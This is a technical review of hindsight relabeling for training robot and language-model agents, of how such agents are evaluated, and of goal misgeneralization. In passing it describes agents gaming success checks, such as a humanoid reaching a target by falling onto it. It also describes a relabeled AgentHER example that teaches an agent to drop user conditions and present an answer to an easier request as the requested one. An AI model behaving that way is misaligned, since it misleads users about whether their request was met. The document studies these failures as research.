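If a goal is a position, a program can read the achieved goal from the state. But suppose someone tells a robot to "put the green container in the bowl", and it puts a roll of tape in the bowl instead. The attempt succeeded at "put the tape in the bowl", but a model has to infer that sentence from camera images and can get it wrong.

Arithmetic is an exception because a program can compute a new label that is certain to be correct. If a language model has to combine 3, 5 and 8 to make 37 and writes 8 × 3 + 5, a program can calculate the result, 29, and make that the target. The model's written reasoning may still mention 37, however. One way to avoid this mismatch is to give the model the puzzle with the new target and train on its new attempts.

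*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces language relabeling to a 2020 method by Cideron and colleagues, which learned to turn the states an agent reached into written instructions. In 2023, Zhang, Liu and colleagues rewrote questions to fit the answers a language model had given. Newer methods use large pretrained models, which can describe an attempt without special training.

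### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many of these methods build on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method from 2024 that is now common for training language models. It runs the current policy several times on the same task and compares the rewards. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely. The group's average takes the place of a learned value function.

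With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of eight gives these advantages:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail, each attempt's reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the policy. A policy that succeeds on 2% of attempts fails all eight 85% of the time.

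Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, call this the "learning cliff" and get past it by adding part of a known solution to a hard math problem as a hint, so that some attempts succeed. They weight each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. In their theory, if the hint raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the successes count for a tenth as much on average. The method raised average accuracy on math benchmarks by 3.9 percentage points over GRPO. Unlike relabeling, which needs only the failed attempts, it requires someone to know at least part of the solution.

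### Learning from Hindsight: relabeling a robot's attempts

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel failures while training vision-language-action (VLA) models. These take camera images and a written instruction as input, and output robot movements. The method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), works as follows:

1. Run the policy eight times on the commanded instruction and score each attempt.
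2. If the average reward is below 0.8, pick one of the failed attempts at random.
3. Give a vision-language model the video of that attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. The model outputs "Nothing" if the gripper didn't touch any object. Otherwise, it writes a short instruction that describes what the robot did.
4. Use the same model to check whether each of the eight attempts completed the new instruction. The reward is 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure.
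5. Train on the group under both instructions, with separate advantages for each.

Step 4 matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If each attempt got its own instruction, all eight would be successes and their advantages would again be 0. With one shared instruction, such as "put the tape in the bowl", if three attempts succeed and five fail, the successes have an advantage of 1.29 and the failures −0.77. Missing failures cause hindsight bias, and rescoring the whole group also keeps some of them.

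The robot made these attempts while following the commanded instruction $g$, but training treats them as attempts at the new instruction $g'$. The exact correction, from hindsight policy gradients, weights each step by the product of the probability ratios for that step and all earlier ones. If the ratio is 0.94 at every step, the product falls to about 0.002 after 100 steps. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and about one in six was so small that the computer rounded it to 0. The largest tenth of the weights made up 69% of the total. Training with these weights did worse than GRPO without relabeling, even after normalizing them to sum to 1.

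LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. The median of this ratio was 0.94. It ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier steps, so it is biased. For example, a robot told to fetch the tape might have approached the table from a different side. Xu and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for much steadier training, and they also cap the total contribution of the relabeled data.

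### How much robot experience it saves

Xu and colleagues tested LfH on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The scenes and objects matched those in the demonstrations the policy had learned from, but the instructions were different. LfH reached GRPO's final performance in 6 training steps instead of about 30, using roughly a fifth as many rollouts. It kept 70–80% of the groups for training, compared with 20–40% for GRPO. Taking more training steps on the same rollouts didn't close the gap. LfH also improved on GRPO with two other VLA models.

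The fivefold saving comes from a measure that divides each task's success rate by its starting value. A rise from 1% to 5% therefore counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 90%. The difference in ordinary success rates can be smaller. On one of the four sets of tasks, LfH had a success rate of 29.1% after 20 steps, and GRPO had 22.8%.

Another baseline was GRPO with a learned progress reward, which scores how far each attempt got with the commanded task. It did worse than LfH and discarded about as many groups as GRPO with the sparse reward. A progress reward can't distinguish between attempts if none of them makes progress on the commanded task, but relabeling can still use an attempt that accomplished something else.

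The largest difference was on a physical robot arm. The researchers first trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks, then gave it a new instruction, "put the green container in the bowl". At first the policy never succeeded, and it often took the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 training attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO. If each test had 32 attempts, as the published settings suggest, those rates correspond to 18 and 7 successes, a gap too large to explain by chance in the tests alone. But each method had only one training run, so chance in training could account for part of the gap.

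The method saves robot time but requires extra computation. In simulation, the vision-language model took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 GPUs. Replacing it with a much smaller model kept most of the improvement.

### AgentHER: relabeling the work of language-model agents

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies relabeling to language-model agents that use websites and software tools. Training pipelines for such agents usually keep only the successful attempts. But an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds none below a price limit may still have compared their prices correctly. AgentHER works offline, from attempts that an agent has already made:

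1. A model classifies the failure and discards attempts with serious errors, such as invented observations, or with no useful results.
2. A model lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. A model writes a new request that the attempt would satisfy. A second model, from a different developer, checks the request against the full record.
4. A program turns each accepted pair of request and attempt into training data.

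The published procedure tries up to three times to relabel each attempt with a new request. Normally both models have to rate the label above a confidence threshold, but if no label passes both checks, the procedure can keep one that only the first model rated highly enough.

*Supervised fine-tuning* on the training data teaches the agent to imitate the attempt when it receives the new request. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same data to make the attempt more likely under the new request relative to the original one, so the agent also learns from its failure at the original request.

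Ding tested this on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on simulated websites, and ToolBench, where agents call online services. On WebArena, the training attempts came from 612 tasks and the tests used the other 200. There were 3,000 failed attempts and 500 successful ones. Compared with training on successes alone, AgentHER raised the success rate by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points across four models on WebArena, and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench.

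Relabeling the 3,000 WebArena failures took 26 minutes and cost $2.98, or about a seventh of a cent per accepted example. Three annotators judged samples of the accepted labels and found 97.1% valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. When only one model checked the labels, 94.1% were valid on WebArena. Each sample had fewer than 170 labels, so this difference could be due to chance.

The tests used models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5 made the original attempts, and GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 learned from them. Current agents fail less often and probably in different ways. Ding's results suggest that the benefit shrinks as agents improve. The first round raised a small Qwen model from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena. Two more rounds, in which the improved model supplied the failures, added 1.4 and 0.3 points, and the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5%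 to 66%.

### When the inferred label is wrong

One of Ding's examples shows how a bad label can pass both checks. The request was to list a user's open issues on a software project, but only those that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them to the 8 with recent updates, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". This was wrong because the other 3 issues were the ones the user wanted.

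AgentHER changed the request to "list all open issues", with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the new request with high confidence because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues, but the agent's final answer still mentioned only 8. An agent that imitates this example learns to leave out issues that the user asked for.

Labels based on video can be wrong in other ways. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the vision-language model labeled the video "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". The separate scoring step may catch such a label, but LfH uses the same model for both steps, so the second step can repeat the first one's mistake. The safeguards do help, since performance fell when the researchers removed the list of objects, the option to output "Nothing" or the option to be unsure.

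In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) trained agents to follow written directions through realistic simulations of buildings. When an agent leaves the demonstrated route, the original directions no longer describe its path, so a vision-language model writes new ones. The agent then learns to imitate its own path when given the new directions. Kim, Kim and Lee measured what happens when training treats every new set of directions as correct.

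To limit the effect of bad labels, the program gives each path a weight based on how well its images match the new directions. One version of the weight also checks whether the landmarks in the text appear in the images. These were the success rates in buildings that the agent hadn't seen during training:

| Weight of the relabeled paths | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No relabeled paths | 57.2% |
| 1 for every path | 58.6% |
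| 0.1 for every path | 59.1% |
| Match between images and text | 61.2% |
| Match that includes landmarks | 62.6% |

Labels at full weight added only 1.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the best weighting. Part of that difference may come from the lower average weight, since the matching scores averaged about 0.3 and Kim and colleagues tried no fixed weight between 0.1 and 1. With a smaller vision-language model as the labeler, the success rate was 58.1%, hardly better than without relabeling. The method added only one point on another dataset, where the directions average about 120 words, probably because long, detailed directions are harder to write correctly.

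Another check is to give the agent the new task and see whether it succeeds. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, do this for agents that operate computers, handle customer requests and edit spreadsheets. When they rewrote the tasks of failed attempts and ran the agent again, it succeeded on roughly half of them. The new run gives an example of the agent acting on the new request, but it takes more time in the environment.

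### Rewriting the attempt as well as the goal

An attempt at one task often contains steps that are useless for another. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025), Hu, Van Durme and colleagues therefore let a language model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. In their example, an agent in a small grid world fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star on the way. Their method, ECHO, writes a short plan for picking up the star and stores it in the agent's memory. If ECHO later writes a shorter plan for the same goal, it replaces the old one. The agent reads the plans in later attempts, and its network doesn't change.

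ECHO infers that the agent *could* have reached the star, but the agent never picked it up, so this isn't a hindsight goal in the usual sense. Inferring goals this way gives the agent more to learn from, but the plans might not work. When Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of the plans to follow, 34 led to the goal. Two failed because they contained impossible steps, and the other four because the agent didn't follow them. Because ECHO keeps the shortest plan, it could also keep one that omits a necessary step, although the researchers say this was very rare.

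In the grid world, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than the same agent's without a memory, and 42% higher than the next best method's. On a second task, where the agent had to find information by asking simulated colleagues, ECHO beat the agent without a memory but was 4.6% less accurate than Reflexion, which stores general comments on past attempts. The best method varied from one simulated organization to another.

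Ding also turned ECHO's rewritten attempts into training data. A small Qwen model trained on them succeeded in 21.6% of WebArena tasks, compared with 26.5% for AgentHER, which leaves the steps unchanged. However, ECHO was designed to fill a memory during use, so this comparison doesn't test it in its intended role.

Li, Wu and colleagues keep the original steps but don't train on all of them. A language model lists every goal an agent achieved during an attempt, even if the attempt succeeded, and marks which actions helped with each goal. For example, an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet might put a mug in the fridge. If it first walked to the microwave for no reason, it isn't trained to imitate that action.

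Easy goals turn up more often than hard ones, so the program also chooses examples with a weight of

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in the example, $n$ is the number that helped, and $\alpha$ sets how much wasted effort matters. With $\alpha = 1$, an example with four useful actions out of four has a weight of 4. With four useful actions out of ten, the weight is 1.6, and a single useful action on its own has a weight of 1.

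Adding this method to two standard training methods raised success by 8–32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With less than a quarter of the demonstrations in the training set, it beat the standard methods trained on all of them. It still needs some demonstrations to train stably.

### Using the outcome to give credit to actions

Knowing how an attempt ended can also help identify which actions mattered, without changing the goal. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) calculates each action's probability under the policy twice, once with the original information and once with the final outcome added. An action gets more credit if adding the outcome raises its probability.

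Suppose an agent finishes a task in two steps. When the policy also receives the outcome, the probability of the first action rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probability of the second stays at 0.5. The ratios are therefore 3 and 1, and dividing them by their average of 2 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, if neither exceeds the method's limits. RELACE multiplies the discounted reward by these weights, compares the result with what other attempts earned from the same state, and adds this comparison to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

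With a small Qwen model, RELACE reached a 96.4% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 90.9% for a method that compares actions from the same state without these weights, and 77.9% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the rates were 79.4%, 73.8% and 71.4%, respectively. Most of the baseline figures come from other papers, so differences in set-up may affect the comparison. RELACE's success rate on WebShop fell to 75.8% when Chakrabarti and Indurthi used the probability with the outcome added, without dividing it by the original probability.

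RELACE helps once some attempts in a group succeed, but not when they all fail, because a reward of 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0. Relabeling can help before the first success.

### Can relabeling teach the wrong behavior?

If someone asks a robot for the green container and it takes the tape, relabeling rewards it for taking the tape. The robot may then learn to take the tape more often, whatever the instruction. If all attempts at the green container fail, GRPO penalizes none of them, so that group doesn't directly discourage the mistake. Relabeling helps only if the policy learns to connect the tape with the word "tape".

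Xu and colleagues checked this on one simulated task, "close the microwave". The policy never succeeded at first and often handled a mug instead, so the new labels included "put the mug inside the microwave". By the end of training, the robot closed the microwave in 94% of attempts when told to and no longer went for the mug. The policy needed instructions that matched what the robot had done. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups but kept the same attempts and rewards, success fell to 0%.

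They also tested whether a simpler change could explain the improvement over GRPO:

- Paraphrasing the original instruction, without changing the rewards, helped only slightly.
- Using the vision-language model to rescore attempts at the original instruction also helped only slightly.
- Giving random rewards to groups that GRPO would have discarded had little effect.

How the policy learns from the new labels also matters. Xu and colleagues adapted a 2023 method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues that imitates relabeled attempts. After 20 steps, it succeeded in only 1.5% of attempts on the set of tasks where GRPO reached 22.8%. The adaptation may not have been the best version of that method, but the result suggests that simply imitating every relabeled attempt can work poorly.

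For language-model agents, the main alternative explanation is that AgentHER trains on more data. Ding tested this with several other sets of training data. These are the success rates of the small Qwen model on the 200 held-out WebArena tasks:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The 3,000 failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures relabeled with random requests | 20.4% |
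| AgentHER without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| AgentHER without DPO | 24.0% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Imitating failures under their original requests did worse than imitating successes alone, so the amount of data can't explain AgentHER's advantage. But imitating the failures under random requests gave 20.4%, 2.6 points better than successes alone. About 30% of AgentHER's total gain therefore appeared even when the requests didn't match the attempts, possibly because the agent learned general skills from the attempts, such as how to navigate the websites. Correct requests account for the other 6.1 points.

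The confidence filter contributed 4.2 points. Without it, annotators judged 15% of the labels invalid, compared with 2.9% for the full method. DPO added 2.5 points, which suggests that it helps to treat an attempt as a success for one request and a failure for another.

A fairer test of the labels would compare them with requests written by people for the same attempts, a comparison Ding leaves for future work. Another would replace the relabeled failures with an equal number of real successes, to measure how much performance an agent loses by learning from relabeled failures instead.

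Success rates also don't measure how an agent fails. AgentHER often turns a failure into a success by dropping a condition from the request, such as a price limit or a date. An agent trained on many such examples might start to ignore conditions it finds hard to meet, and present the answer to an easier request as if it were what the user wanted. Ding's agents completed more of their tasks as requested, so any such effect didn't outweigh the benefits. But even the best version of the small Qwen model failed about 70% of the time, and Ding didn't measure how many of those failures were answers to an easier request.

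## Testing a goal-conditioned agent

An agent's success rate depends on when the program checks for success, which goals it commands and where the attempts start. Two tests of the same agent can therefore give very different results.

### Four measures that can disagree

A test can record whether the agent satisfied the commanded goal at any point during the attempt, whether it satisfied the goal at the end, how many steps it spent at the goal, and how many steps it took to get there. Suppose three agents make attempts that last 50 steps. The first always reaches the goal at step 10, leaves on the next step and never returns. The second always arrives at step 30 and stays. In half of its attempts, the third arrives at step 10 and stays, and in the rest it never arrives.

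| Agent | Success at any moment | Success at the end | Average steps at the goal | Steps to arrive, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through | 100% | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| Slow but reliable | 100% | 100% | 21 | 30 |
| Fast but unreliable | 50% | 50% | 20.5 | 10 |

The second and third agents spend nearly the same amount of time at the goal, although the third fails half the time. The third agent even has a lower average number of steps to arrive, because that average leaves out its failures. If each failure counts as 50 steps, its average rises to 30, the same as that of the reliable second agent.

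Trained agents can reach a target reliably without staying there. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a target as soon as possible. Increasing the depth of its networks from 4 layers to 32 raised the share of attempts in which it reached the target from below 40% to 100%. But it spent almost no time there, because it threw itself at the target and fell over. A robot arm reached 90% success at pushing a cube to a target, but hit the cube so hard that the cube didn't stay there.

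The researchers then redefined arrival as staying at the goal for several steps in a row, 32 for the humanoid and 20 for the arm. The humanoid learned to slow down and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal. Even without this change, a four-legged robot in a maze overshot the goal slightly but turned back and spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps there.

Papers differ in when they count an attempt as a success. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked the robot-arm tasks at the end of the attempt but counted success at any step in the bit-flipping puzzle, where every action flips a bit, so the agent can't stay at the goal. Vélez García and colleagues count success at any step for robot arms too. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn from video, does the same, so briefly lifting an object is enough. Bortkiewicz and colleagues report both how often the agent reaches the goal at any moment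 and how much time it spends near it. In their tests, a loss adapted from direct preference optimization gave one of the highest success rates, but policies trained with it stayed at the goal for less time.

The right measure of success depends on whether the task requires the agent to stay at the goal or only to reach it. A robot that rings a doorbell only has to press it once, while a robot that parks a car has to leave it in the space. It still helps to report both the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal at any point and the share in which it ends there, because the difference is how often the agent reaches the goal and then loses it.

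### Which goals to command

Success on hindsight goals flatters an agent, because these are goals it already reaches. In the extreme case, an arm that never touches the box has a perfect record at leaving the box where it started. For a less extreme case, suppose an agent mostly makes short pushes:

| Distance to the goal | Success rate | Share of hindsight goals | Share of commanded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
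| Up to 20 cm | 95% | 90% | One third |
| 20 to 40 cm | 40% | 10% | One third |
| 40 to 60 cm | 5% | None | One third |

The agent succeeds on 89.5% of the hindsight goals but only 47% of the commanded ones, so the test should use commanded goals. It should also leave out goals that the starting state already satisfies and report the success rate for each distance to the goal. If there are obstacles, distance should be measured as the number of steps needed to reach the goal, not as a straight line.

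A test can also separate goals by whether any training rollout contains a full route to them from the start. If the agent reaches distant goals that have such a route but fails at equally distant goals without one, it probably can't join pieces of different rollouts. If it fails at both, the problem is more likely to be the length of the route. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues tested the effect of length by making a maze four times as large while keeping the goal region the same size. Contrastive learning fell below 30% success, while their method stayed above 80%.

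When the list of goals is fixed, researchers can report results for each goal separately. Matthews and colleagues needed these separate results to discover that their all-goals network improved on hard goals but got worse on some easy ones.

Success rates can also depend on where objects start. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action (VLA) models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks with written instructions. In six of the ten tasks in one group, the target object starts in the same place every time. The researchers moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the new positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, to avoid penalizing models for failing at impossible tasks. Two models, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded in about 98% of the standard attempts. With the target moved, X-VLA succeeded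 in 22.1% and π0.5 in 89.5%.

Further training can widen this gap. After extra training on one task, π0.5 still succeeded every time from the standard positions, but its success rate at the new ones fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Success also depends on how many actions the robot carries out before it looks again. When π0.5 carried out 50 actions at a time instead of 10, its success rate at the new positions dropped from 89.5% to 40.2%.

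Splitting a test into groups leaves fewer attempts in each. *SOLE-R1* typically uses ten attempts per evaluation on a physical robot. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in six or fewer of ten attempts about 12% of the time, so small differences between groups are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Comparing predicted values with results

Comparing value estimates with the discounted rewards the agent then collects can expose more than hindsight bias, especially if the test does it separately for each group of goals. With the arrival reward, the average discounted reward is lower than the success rate because later successes count for less. Suppose a test with $\gamma = 0.98$ gives these results:

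| Commanded goals | Predicted value | Average discounted reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.85 | 0.83 | 98% |
| Far, full route in the training data | 0.42 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Far, no full route | 0.40 | 0.09 | 20% |

In the second row, the value of 0.42 is slightly too high despite the 90% success rate, because discounting over about 40 unrewarded steps brings the correct value just below 0.42. In the third row, the value is more than four times too high. An average over all three groups would hide this difference.

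If attempts end at the first success, $1 + (1-\gamma)V$ converts step-penalty values to the same scale, so −30 becomes 0.4.

The time limit can distort the comparison. A goal 60 unrewarded steps away has a value of 0.30 if the agent can keep going, but a test that stops after 50 steps records a reward of 0. Test attempts should therefore be long enough for the agent to finish.

Poor generalization can also cause overestimates for goals the agent can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these "feasibility delusions". Reducing these errors makes agents that plan by choosing their own intermediate targets less likely to favor bad ones.

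### Passing in training while pursuing something else

An agent can have accurate values without having learned the intended goal. If two goals always coincide during training, an agent that pursues either one gets the same reward. In situations where the goals differ, it may competently pursue the wrong one. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, and it can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designer intended.

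The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

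The researchers also examined the value network. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest beside the wall there. The presence of the coin made no clear difference. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 attempts that got that far. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the value network had learned to assign high values to positions beside the wall.

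A repeat of the experiment shows why a test needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. Without that comparison, the agent's score might look like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better than the program because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

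More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they randomized the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. Relabeling alone can't supply this variety, because if every rollout that reaches the coin also reaches the end of the level, no choice of hindsight goal can separate reaching the coin from reaching the end.

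A low score in the new setting could also mean that the agent has lost its ability to act. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring the agent on the suspected wrong goal and on levels where the intended and wrong goals coincide. If both scores stay high, the agent is capable but is pursuing the wrong goal.

### The same test for robots that follow instructions

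The CoinRun agent had only one goal and received no command. An agent that does receive commands can learn to ignore them if each training scene always comes with the same one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this by giving VLA models new, feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. They recorded how often each model did the new task and how often it did the one it had trained on in that scene:

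| Model | Standard test | No instruction | New instruction: new task | New instruction: old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The models could still move objects, but they often moved the wrong ones. On one group of tasks, removing the object from the old task raised the average success rate on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. Fang and colleagues also calculated the robot's movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerated the difference. When a separately trained model calculated the movement without the instruction, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%.

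In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified version of π0 succeeded in 62.5% of LIBERO attempts when every instruction was a generic command such as "do something". Its success rate was 96.2% on one group of tasks, but only 5.4% on a group where all ten tasks share one scene and the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart.

Ide and colleagues' test in that shared scene seems to give the opposite result. When they swapped the instructions between tasks, every model they tested did the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of attempts and never did the original one. But the models had trained on all ten instructions in that scene, so they had needed to use the words during training. Swapping familiar commands is therefore an easier test than giving a command that is new to the scene. Adding two irrelevant words to the instruction also cut the success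 rates of two of these models by more than 50 percentage points.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for wrong goals more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach another object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

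The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents generally followed shape more than color, and features of the first goal still attracted them after they had trained on the second. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to guess before testing which feature an agent has learned to pursue.

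### From symptom to cause

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table includes a check for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stops beside a wall | A distance reward that ignores the wall, or value estimates that do | Whether the reward or value falls along the correct detour |
| Never touches the object | Hindsight goals that match the object's starting position, or a distance reward that penalizes clumsy pushes | The share of training rollouts in which the object moved |
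| Takes risky shortcuts | Hindsight bias, a low discount, or a step penalty that stops when the agent fails | Predicted values against actual rewards, then training with more random goals or a higher discount |
| Reaches near goals only | Too little experience of distant goals, or values too imprecise over long routes | Success by distance, with and without a full route in the training data |
| Reaches the goal but doesn't stay | Training that rewards only the first arrival | Success at any moment against success at the end |
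| Satisfies the tolerance but not the purpose | A success test that leaves out something important, such as whether the gripper has let go of the cube | Recordings of successful attempts, and a second test for the missing condition or for side effects |
| Does a familiar task whatever the command | Training scenes that always came with the same command | New commands in familiar scenes, with separate scores for the old and new tasks |
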